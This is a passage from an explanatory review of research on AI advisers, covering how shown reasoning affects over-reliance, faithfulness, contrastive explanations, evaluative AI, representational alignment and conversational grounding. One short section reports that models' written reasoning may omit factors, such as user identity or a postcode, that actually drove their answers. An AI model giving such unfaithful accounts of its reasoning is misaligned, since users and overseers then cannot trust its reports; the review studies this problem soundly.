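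One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three separate lines of reasoning that all supported the recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, private knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
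| Accuracy gain from private knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants all relied less on the AI once they knew something it didn't, but those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less, and their accuracy improved less. Haste and ignorance of the AI's inputs don't explain this result, because participants had already made a first decision and knew exactly what information the AI lacked. Extensive reasoning was hardly more persuasive than brief reasoning, which doesn't fit well with the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found.

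The paper's title overstates the result somewhat. People who saw extensive reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the benefit of their private knowledge. The gain is also measured from the first half of the experiment to the second, and showing reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, so part of the smaller gain reflects a better starting point.

Because the model's original reasoning was too long, Chen and colleagues displayed a version condensed by a language model. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons in favour of the final decision, told as if the writer were "figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they ruled out any ending that left the decision in doubt. The condensed reasoning therefore argued for one side but read like open-minded thought. Commercial chatbots also shorten their reasoning, so this is a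 realistic test of what users see, but the original reasoning, with its hesitations and changes of direction, might have had a different effect.

### When reasoning and evidence help

Other results are more favourable. In the first half of the hiring experiment, where the person had no private knowledge, showing reasoning improved accuracy a little. In the fact-checking study, showing raters the evidence the system had found also raised overall accuracy. The matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' work helped people recognise wrong answers.

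The earlier distinction between bias and discrimination can explain the difference. A display can make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, or it can help them tell right advice from wrong. The hiring arguments seem mainly to have made people accept more advice. Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people in the first half, when they had the same information, and less accurate in the second, when they also knew the personality rating. Accepting more of the AI's advice therefore helped in the first half and hurt in the second.

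A phrase such as "I am not sure" can help users recognise when the system is wrong, provided it appears more often with wrong answers. Evidence that users are able to check can also help. The fact-checkers saw what the system had found but not its verdict, so they had to weigh the evidence themselves. This suggests that designers should leave out a display that looks equally convincing beside right and wrong answers whenever users are likely to know something important that the system doesn't.

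### Readable reasoning and truthful reasoning

A system's reasoning can also be clear and convincing without being faithful, which is researchers' term for reasoning that truthfully reports how the system arrived at its answer. For example, a hiring system might reject candidates because of their postcode but write that they lack experience. Users who believed this explanation would wrongly expect a more experienced candidate from the same postcode to succeed.

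As described earlier, knowing who the user is can slightly change a model's answers, but the newest models rarely mention it in their written reasoning, so that reasoning may not be faithful. Faithfulness alone isn't enough, because a printout of all the activity in a neural network would be perfectly faithful, but no user could learn anything from it.

Hong and Roth point out that an explanation composed after the fact may still help people predict the system, so simulatability can't establish whether the reasoning is faithful. A more direct check is to change one detail of the case and run the system again. If changing only the postcode changes the decision, and the reasoning never mentions the postcode, the reasoning has left out a factor that affected the decision. Developers can run this check on thousands of cases, but a user with a single case usually can't.

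Users are also poor at finding faults in reasoning by reading it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with the verdict and trusted the model more were less likely to notice errors in its reasoning. Making reasoning easier to read may not solve this. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people checked answers to mathematical word problems. They found reasoning rewritten for users more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning, but they judged the answers no more accurately with it. The rewritten version was considerably longer, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

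### Familiar errors or useful ones

Another way to make a system predictable is to give it errors that resemble the user's own. The drawback, as the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed, is that such a system has less to add. Their further results show how this trade-off works:

| | Aid errs where most people err | Aid errs where most people are right |
|---|---|---|
| Aid contradicts the person's first answer | 26% of cases | 57% of cases |
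| Person accepts right advice that contradicts them | 47% | 36% |
| Person accepts wrong advice that contradicts them | 34% | 12% |

The last two rows are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. People followed the unfamiliar aid less readily, but it contradicted them so much more often that it changed more decisions, about 15 in 100 cases compared with 11.

Estimates from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people are worse at telling good advice from bad when an aid's errors resemble human ones, although the researchers themselves see no evidence of this effect. People accepted right advice more often than wrong advice by 24 percentage points with the unfamiliar aid, but by only 13 points with the humanlike aid. The likely reason is that the unfamiliar aid made its mistakes on cases that most people found easy, so they could see that it was wrong. The humanlike aid made its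 mistakes on hard cases, where even people who had the right answer were probably unsure of it.

A system can be hard to predict in general and still make mistakes that are easy to catch. People rated the humanlike aid 0.6 points more predictable on a five-point scale, but nobody tested whether they could predict it better. But people using the unfamiliar aid also rejected nearly two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them.

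Anthis and colleagues suggest a way to reduce that drawback. They distinguish between a system that behaves as people expect from the start and one whose behaviour people can clearly see and learn. A calculator is very different from a human mathematician, but people know what it can and can't do. A designer could therefore accept unfamiliar errors if they follow a pattern that users can learn, such as "unreliable when wax covers the eardrum". If two systems are equally accurate, the one whose failures can be described this simply is probably the better adviser, even if its errors are less like a doctor's. The designer can then tell users the pattern, let them practise on cases with known answers, and test whether they foresee the failures.

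The form of the advice can be familiar even when its content is new. Collins, Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a student who is stuck on a proof. A system that lists theorems the student already knows is easy to follow but doesn't help. A system that replies in unreadable notation may give the solution, but the student can't use it. A better system starts from the proof the student has sketched and suggests one new step, which the student can check and then try to add to the proof.

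## Explaining where the user's reasoning and the system's differ

A doctor who asks why the ear software chose "otitis media with effusion" probably had another diagnosis in mind. If they expected a healthy ear, a useful answer would cite signs of fluid, such as a dull eardrum. If they expected an acute infection, which also produces fluid, it would include the fact that the eardrum isn't red and bulging. A full list of reasons for the label would leave the doctor to work out which mattered.

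When people ask "why this?", they usually mean "why this and not what I expected?" The alternative they expected is called the foil, and a contrastive explanation compares it with the recommendation. An explanation that uses the wrong foil may be true, but it is useless to the person who asked. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he famously replied, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

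In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how people work out an unstated foil. About 50 people read 15 short scenarios, each with a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged the same alternatives in other ways. The choices correlated more strongly with what people thought could have happened instead, once they knew what had happened (0.82), than with what people had expected beforehand (0.58). Suppose a room is hot, Frank wants it cooler, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Beforehand, one might expect Frank to act. Someone who then hears that Sally opened the window is more likely to wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning than why Frank didn't act.

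Language models were less reliable at this. GPT-5.2's most common choice matched people's in 10 of the 15 scenarios, while random guessing among the three options would match about 5. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that chatbot users may need to state the foil themselves. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, also suggests letting users ask "why did you do X instead of F?" Its contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones and led people to report more trust and better understanding, though these self-reports don't show that people understood the software better.

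### From two predictions to an explanation

Many users will accept or reject a recommendation without asking anything, so the adviser has to predict the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, for a task in which people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Their method predicts the best answer and the user's answer, finds the dimensions on which the two differ, and puts the difference into words.

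One scoring formula with two sets of weights predicted both answers. One set came from an expert's 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises, and the other from 100 choices that 20 online workers made without help.

Suppose the expert gives a weight of 3 to intensity (how well the exercise suits the person's fitness), 2 to the person's goal and 1 to their preference. The user's weights are 1, 1 and 3. Option A suits the person's fitness and goal but not their preference, so it scores (1, 1, 0). Option B scores (0, 1, 1).

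| | Intensity | Goal | Preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, user's weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Option B, user's weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Option A, expert's weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Option B, expert's weights | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A minus B, expert's weights | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The expert prefers A by 5 to 3, while the user will probably choose B by 4 to 2, so B is the foil. For each dimension, the adviser then calculates:

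weighted difference = expert's weight × (A's score − B's score)

The result is (3, 0, −1), so the explanation should mention that A suits the person's fitness much better, although B is closer to what they enjoy. It can leave out the goal because both options serve it equally well.

Natalie, a character in the experiment, was 62 and not very active, and she wanted more muscle and flexibility. The system recommended Pilates and predicted that many people would choose resistance training. An ordinary explanation covered intensity, goal and preference in turn. The contrastive one first mentioned that resistance training has the advantage of building more muscle, then explained only why Pilates is better for flexibility. GPT-4 wrote both explanations, but the scoring models determined which differences the contrastive one could mention.

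The method uses the user's weights only to find the foil, which may leave the real disagreement unexplained. In the example with A and B, the user already knows that A is better for fitness and B for preference, but mistakenly gives preference three times the weight of fitness. An explanation that only names these two advantages might therefore not change their mind. With the user's weights, the difference between the options is (1, 0, −3). Comparing this with the expert's (3, 0, −1) shows that the adviser needs to tell the user that fitness matters more than preference. A user who wrongly thought A was too strenuous would need a different correction, so the adviser may also have to infer the belief behind the choice.

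### What people learned

In the experiment, 628 people judged five cases alone, then 14 cases with one form of help or none, and finally five more alone. Their accuracy on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five, measures what they learned.

| Help during the 14 cases | Accuracy with help | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
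| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random answer | – | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the user's own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted answer later did 8 percentage points better on their own than people who had seen ordinary explanations. That is less than half a question out of five, but it came from changing only what the explanation said. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned, so a team should test its users without the adviser instead of asking them whether they learned from it.

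The contrasts did not improve decisions while people had help. The system was right in 10 of the 14 cases (71%), so people would have done better by copying it. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 14%, compared with 29% among people without help. These cases were a hard test, because people were already inclined to choose the system's wrong suggestions, and the foil beside each one was also wrong.

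It's unclear how much predicting the user's answer contributed to learning. A random foil led to 6 points less learning than a predicted one, but this difference could be due to chance. Using the user's own first answer as the foil did no better than using the prediction, though it should be the perfect foil. This may be because users whose first answer matched the system's recommendation saw an ordinary explanation instead of a contrastive one. The predictions were also weak. The user model described an average person, and in a test on pairs of exercises it picked the one people preferred only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Buçinca and colleagues expect models of individual users to work better, but haven't tried them.

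Naming a foil can also do harm. People who rejected the system's suggestion chose the foil more often when it was on the screen, even when the researchers had picked it at random. Participants read that "many people" would choose it, which they may have taken as a recommendation. A team should therefore check whether naming a common mistake leads more users to make it.

The results come from online workers who did a simple task with plenty of facts to learn and took the final test immediately afterward. Nobody knows whether the learning lasts, or whether doctors would learn the same way about their own specialty.

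### Can the user check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues instead that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user check the answer. If a system says that a maze has a way out, the user can either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. How the system found the path doesn't matter, so for a single decision Fok and Weld care less about whether an explanation faithfully describes the system's reasoning.

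The same kind of explanation can let users check the system's answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can be enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but users can't tell from highlighted praise whether a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. Five used explanations that let people check the AI's answer, and all five achieved complementarity. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it when shown just the AI's answer and confidence, with no explanation. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and tasks such as mazes and trivia differ from predicting crime or house prices in many ways besides how easily people can check an answer.

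Fok and Weld's argument fits Buçinca and colleagues' results on over-reliance. Users could check that Natalie wanted flexibility, but unless they knew about exercise, they had to trust the system that Pilates was better for it. The argument doesn't conflict with the gain in learning, because it covers only the decision at hand. The two approaches can also be combined. When users must decide which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect a path to the recommended exit to help little, because users would still have to find the others. Showing the shortest path to each exit would let users compare them.

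Newer work supports part of this view. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw a system's verdicts on eight claims and could click to open two source documents for each claim. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which gives detailed figures for this experiment, reports that about 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study cited in *Show me the evidence*, people given links to outside sources clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time.

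| Explanation shown with the documents | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the system's uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

People told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well with and without a written explanation. Since everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. But it suggests that designers should make the evidence easy to check before they spend much effort on writing explanations. For instance, an adviser that answers a question about a lease should show the relevant clause.

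An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let people check the system's advice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) evaluates explanations by whether they contain relevant information that the person isn't already using. Its re-analysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations helped people spot deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether texts were positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations offered little that people hadn't already taken into account. The paper's standard is that people do better with explanations than they would alone, which is easier to meet than Fok and Weld's standard of complementarity. Like the contrastive method, its approach starts from what users are missing. It suggests having a sample of people do the task without explanations first, then choosing the explanations that add the most to what those people already use.

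### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that contrastive explanations are still persuasion, because the system chooses an answer and then gives reasons why the alternative is worse. Buçinca and colleagues' explanations mention the alternative's advantages, but they always support the recommendation. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which lets the user choose a hypothesis and shows the evidence for and against it.

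In Miller's example, a doctor examines a patch of skin that could be any of seven conditions. The system narrows them down to three without indicating which is most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the system lists the patch's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for this diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who kept an open mind did little better than those who fixated on their first idea. The trainees who did best formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

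Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. For each feature of a house, their system calculated:

weight of evidence = log (share of houses in this price range with the feature / share of other houses with it)

If 60% of expensive houses are new and 20% of other houses are, newness has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against it. The study had 302 people judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price:

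| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction and the evidence on it | 82% | 74% |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 59% | 54% |
| The evidence on all three prices, without the prediction | 76% | 53% |

People who saw the prediction agreed with it almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Those who saw the evidence on all three prices were better at telling the difference and took about the same time. However, the AI was wrong on half the houses, which favours any display that makes people follow it less. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people agreed with it at the same rates, those who saw the prediction would be right at least 74% of the time, and those who saw all the evidence at most 73%. Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, it clearly supported a medium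 price and counted against a high one, so people chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

Later experiments have been less favourable. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy was about the same with a recommendation, with evidence alone and with no AI. But people with evidence alone took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those with only a recommendation took 28.9.

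Benk and Miller see an advantage in showing people evidence without a recommendation. Recommendations made people say that a theme was present on less evidence, a shift the researchers call a "hidden bias", while people who explored the evidence themselves kept about the same threshold as people without AI. But people without AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was present, so recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that's better depends on whether it's worse to miss a theme or to see one that isn't there.

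Miller recommends evaluative AI for serious, infrequent decisions where the user is accountable and has time to explore. It would suit a doctor with one puzzling patient better than a radiologist with 100 scans to read that day.

### Requiring a first answer

An adviser doesn't have to predict the foil if it asks users for their own answer before it shows a recommendation. Psychologists' judge-advisor experiments work this way. Researchers also use this step, which they call a form of cognitive forcing, to make people think before they see the advice. Le and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that it reduces over-reliance. But radiologists who had to answer first used the AI's advice less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

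Buçinca and colleagues did not find the usual reduction in accepting wrong advice. People who answered first accepted 59% of it, almost the same share as those who saw an ordinary explanation straight away. The researchers suspect that an explanation aimed at the user's own answer is more persuasive, and that this cancels out the benefit of thinking first. These users also felt less competent and less free to make their own choice than those who saw contrasts with a predicted answer. People may find it unpleasant to have a system repeatedly point out what is wrong with their answers.

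Other designs ask users for explanations as well as answers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people often didn't read explanations in detail. It suggests that users could explain their own decision while the AI helps them analyse how each feature affects it. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a system with a mode in which users restate an explanation in their own words. The system uses the restatement to identify what they understood and correct any misunderstandings.

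A team could ask users for a first answer in only a random tenth of cases, and use those answers to test the user model that predicts foils for the rest. Suppose the model correctly predicts 50% of users' wrong answers, but always guessing the most common wrong answer for each kind of case would also get 50% right. The model then adds nothing, and the team can use the most common wrong answer as the foil until it has a better model.

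## Checking that user and system share the same concepts

An explanation can address the exact alternative the user had in mind and still fail because the user and the system use the same words differently. Suppose the ear software labels a photograph "chronic otitis media" and the doctor disagrees. The doctor may have missed a small hole at the edge of the eardrum, so that the two are working from different facts. Or both may have detected the hole but use the word "chronic" differently. The doctor, like the one in the earlier example, defines it by duration and knows that the hole is only two weeks old.

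The doctor and the software may also divide the domain differently. The doctor might sort ears by whether an infection is active and how long it has lasted. The software learned from still pictures, so it sorts ears by what is visible and has no category for "active for months" under any name.

More explanation in the software's own terms helps only if the software and the doctor disagree about the facts. A doctor who classifies holes by duration will accept the software's outline of the hole, its measurements and its 98% confidence, and still reject the label. A definition will solve the problem if they only disagree about what the word means, but if their categories differ, even a perfect definition won't tell the doctor what they wanted to know.

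*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes differing judgements from differing representations. One of its examples is that stars look the same size all year round. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe took this as confirmation of their view, since the Earth would then always be equally far from the stars. Those who put the Sun at the centre did too, because they thought the stars were too distant for the Earth's movement to matter. More observations of this kind could not have settled the dispute.

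People often don't notice such differences. Oktar and colleagues cite research on words for common animals and politicians, which estimated that 10 to 30 variants of each concept exist in the population, though people assumed that others shared theirs. They also worry that training a language model to give answers people agree with could hide the problem, because its answers may match people's even when its concepts don't.

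### Comparing similarity judgements

A single answer can reveal a disagreement, but it takes many judgements to tell whether a user and a system organise a domain differently. Representational alignment is the degree to which the same things are similar in two representations. To measure it, researchers have people rate the similarity of pairs of items, and they usually calculate how close the same items are in the system's internal activity. They then compare the two sets of scores.

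A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the pairs, because people and systems may use a scale differently. If there are no ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs. A result of 1 means that both sides put the pairs in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite.

Suppose a doctor and a system compare four ear photographs. A shows a dry hole in the eardrum, B a hole with discharge, C clear fluid behind an intact eardrum, and D an intact eardrum that is red and bulging. With made-up scores, the six pairs might look like this:

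| Pair | Doctor's score | System's score | Doctor's rank | System's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| C and D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. The doctor and the system both group the two intact eardrums together, and likewise the two with holes. They disagree about B and D, which the doctor finds fairly similar, perhaps because both ears have an active infection, but the system rates as the least similar pair. The team should ask the doctor what B and D have in common. It should also look at the raw scores, because those for A and D differ as much as those for B and D (0.3 against 0.6), but the rank of A and D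 hardly changes.

No one could have identified B and D from the 0.66 alone. A system that ranked every pair one or two places off could get the same score but would need a different fix. With so few pairs, the score could also be luck, since a random order would do at least this well about 9% of the time. Adding items makes the result more reliable but takes much more work, because 20 photographs make 190 pairs and 100 make 4,950.

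Even a perfect score doesn't show that both sides use words the same way. Oktar and colleagues point out that what looks red to one person may look green to another, yet both can agree that red is closer to purple than to green. Similarly, a doctor and a system could agree on every similarity but swap two disease names. The team should have both sides name the items as well as compare them. It should also compare the system with individual users, because the average of several different concepts may not match anyone's.

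### Does alignment help people learn?

In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn more from a machine whose representation is like theirs. Each of 480 online participants saw a grid of blank squares or stick-figure dinosaurs, which belonged to hidden categories. A machine teacher labeled one item from each category, and the participant had to work out the labels of the rest.

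The teacher picked the item closest to the centre of each category on its own grid. But the researchers had shuffled that grid by varying amounts, so an example typical for the teacher could be unusual for the participant. They measured alignment by how far the items had moved.

Participants generally did better with better-aligned teachers. A teacher that made no mistakes but had an alignment of only 0.3 led to about the same accuracy as one with an alignment of 0.8 that was wrong 40% of the time. However, the researchers simulated these mistakes afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and marking the participants again. No participant ever saw a wrong example, so the result can't show how people respond to a teacher who misleads them. The effect of alignment was less clear when each category was a column of the grid, an arrangement that people didn't seem to expect.

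An adviser normally has many users, who may not all share the same representation. In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues had a teacher choose the examples that would work best for a whole class. Simulated students did well when taught alone, but their accuracy dropped quickly as the class grew. The researchers also assigned students to teachers based on both alignment and accuracy. Compared with giving everyone the most accurate teacher, this raised average accuracy from 37% to 38% in one set of simulations and made no difference in another. Alignment seems more promising as a reason to adapt examples to each user than as a way to choose between ready-made systems.

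### Training a system on human similarities

A team can also change the system's representation. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this for models that process images in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They started from human choices in an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. The choice shows which two pictures the person finds most alike, without a rating scale.

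Human choices are expensive to collect, so the researchers first adjusted one model to imitate both the choices and people's uncertainty about them. It matched 61.7% of choices it had not seen, close to the limit of about 66.7% that exists because people choose inconsistently. This model judged a large new set of picture triplets, and the researchers trained other models on its judgements.

To test the result, they collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplets. The table shows how often the models picked the same picture as most people did:

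| What the choice depends on | Models before | Models after | One person compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences, such as animal or plant | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were worst at broad differences, where guessing would score 33%. One represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it represented lizards as similar to other animals. A single score for all three kinds of triplets would have hidden the weakness on broad differences, since most of the models were already good at category boundaries.

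Training also made the models uncertain about the same pictures as people. For broad differences, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This could help users anticipate when a system will be uncertain, but Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test their models as advisers. They also note that concepts may differ between individuals and cultures, which training on pooled judgements doesn't address.

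### Letting the user correct the system

Users can correct a concept bottleneck model in the middle of a decision, when they can't retrain it. The model first estimates whether each named concept is present, then uses only those estimates to make its prediction.

Suppose the ear software scores acute infection as fluid + bulging − 1, and fluid without acute infection as fluid − bulging. It estimates fluid at 0.9 and bulging at 0.8, so the scores are 0.7 and 0.1, and it diagnoses acute infection. The doctor sees that the eardrum is flat and changes bulging to 0. The scores become −0.1 and 0.9, and the software changes its diagnosis to fluid without acute infection.

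The correction works because "bulging" has the same meaning for the doctor and the system. If the people who labelled the training pictures used the word more loosely than the doctor does, the doctor will keep correcting that concept in the same direction. A team that records corrections can spot this and fix the definition. But if the doctor's diagnosis depends on how long the ear has been discharging fluid, and duration isn't one of the named concepts, the doctor has nothing to correct. The team would have to add duration as a concept and ask the doctor for its value.

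When the user and the system are each missing different facts, the system first has to find out which of them needs updating. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for a robot and a person who are preparing a dinner party together. It allows that each may know something the other doesn't, whereas earlier methods assumed that one side was right and corrected the other.

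The robot keeps a list of facts and predicts what the person will do. If it expects them to set six places and they set seven, it describes the difference and asks about it. A language model is used to determine from the reply whose list is incomplete. If the person says that a seventh guest is coming, the robot adds the guest to its list and explains the change. If the person has miscounted, the robot tells them the missing fact and asks them to repeat it in their own words. The researchers plan to measure alignment by counting how many facts they would have to edit to make the two lists match.

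Moorman and colleagues describe a planned experiment but no results. Their plan covers only cases in which both sides start with true but incomplete information, so it leaves out false beliefs. The method also works only for facts that both sides can state in the same terms. It could supply the ear software with the fact that a hole is two weeks old, but the software could use that fact only if it had a way to represent duration.

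*Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) suggests a shared vocabulary for reasoning. The user and the system both set out elements such as their purpose, evidence, assumptions, inferences and the consequences of their conclusion. The user can then say which element is wrong instead of rejecting the whole answer. A tenant might tell an adviser, "You are assuming that my lease has a fixed end date." A doctor might say, "Your concept of chronic disease is too broad." The adviser could correct the first error by changing one fact, but the second would require a new definition.

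This is a good way to find out what kind of mismatch a team is dealing with, although Dasgupta and colleagues haven't tested it with users. The assumptions a system lists need the same check for faithfulness as its other written reasoning.

### Building common ground in conversation

People repair most mismatches by talking. Common ground is what both parties to a conversation know, and know that they share. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarises a theory in which a statement becomes common ground only once there is enough evidence that the other person has understood and accepted it. Showing a definition on screen therefore doesn't make it common ground. An adviser gets better evidence by asking, "By chronic, do you mean that there is a hole, or that it has lasted more than three months?"

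Early chatbots rarely did this. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took real conversations, gave GPT-3.5 everything said up to a certain point, and compared its next message with what the human supporter or teacher had written:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions, emotional support | 3.1% | 0% |
| Clarifying questions, teaching | 3.8% | 0.6% |
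| Acknowledgements, emotional support | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Acknowledgements, teaching | 16.6% | 5.7% |

A revised prompt raised the share of clarifying questions in emotional support to 1.2%, but the model didn't ask them at the points where people had asked them. An adviser has to ask often enough and at the right moments.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real chatbot use. The chatbots asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. The paper's statement that people are three times more likely to clarify compares human users with chatbot assistants. When people played the assistant in another set of conversations, they also clarified in only 2% of turns.

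Other differences were larger. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Users had to correct the assistant or rephrase their request in about 23% of turns with chatbots and about 7% with people. The human assistants handled different requests, so the comparison is rough. Misunderstandings also tended to continue, which is a good reason to check the meaning of an important word early. In one set of logs, 12% of first turns dealt with a misunderstanding, but 30% of turns immediately after such a turn did.

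Common ground should also make later exchanges shorter and more accurate. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* by Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), one partner described 12 baskets with no obvious names so that the other could put them in the right order. They did this over four rounds with the same baskets. Pairs of people settled on short descriptions such as "scary rodent", and their accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. The model kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. It also asked for unnecessary confirmation, so newer models may check too much instead of too little.

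Part of the decline occurred simply because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off its reasoning to keep the conversation fast. When two copies of GPT-5.2 worked together without reasoning, accuracy fell to 77% by the fourth round. With reasoning on, it was 92% to 100%, although the researchers ran each of these versions at most twice. They see no sign of common ground even with reasoning on, because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but it was already so high that it had little room to improve.

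Pointing can replace some talking. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve picture puzzles with GPT-4.1, with one side giving instructions and the other placing the pieces. The pairs solved more puzzles when the instructor could see the other's progress. Human pairs usually talk more when they lack a shared view, but these pairs used about as many words either way. An adviser that marks the hole on the photograph is therefore likely to be understood more reliably than one that describes where it is.

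Even after a good question, users may check the advice less because they feel understood. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people plans for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Some plans broke a stated requirement, for example by delivering the lock in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

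| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people accept more plans, both sound and flawed, without making them much better or worse at telling the two apart. Some of this was reasonable, because the plans fitted the preferences people had just given, while people who got no questions received plans based on randomly chosen preferences. More worryingly, people accepted 60% of flawed plans when the flaw was in a part the questions had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Someone who had said they would install the lock themselves saw that the plan matched this and could easily overlook the delivery date. After asking a question, an adviser should list the user's requirements beside its answer so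 that the user can check each one.

An adviser can't confirm the meaning of every word, but it can use the value of asking, the measure applied earlier to questions about a lease, to help choose which words to check. It should check "chronic" only if the two meanings would lead to different treatment. It should also store the agreed definition for the next conversation, because a note that the user "asked about chronic ear disease" wouldn't include it.

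### When human concepts cost accuracy

A system may be accurate partly because it uses patterns that people have no names for. If software that diagnoses ear disease from pictures can use only the signs that doctors recognise, it will have to ignore any other pattern that predicts disease. It may also repeat any mistakes in the doctors' concepts.

The evidence is mixed on whether systems perform better when their representations are more like people's. Oktar and colleagues cite work showing that training a model to be more accurate can make its representation less like people's. They also cite a finding that the relationship may be U-shaped, with very similar and very dissimilar systems both doing better than those in between.

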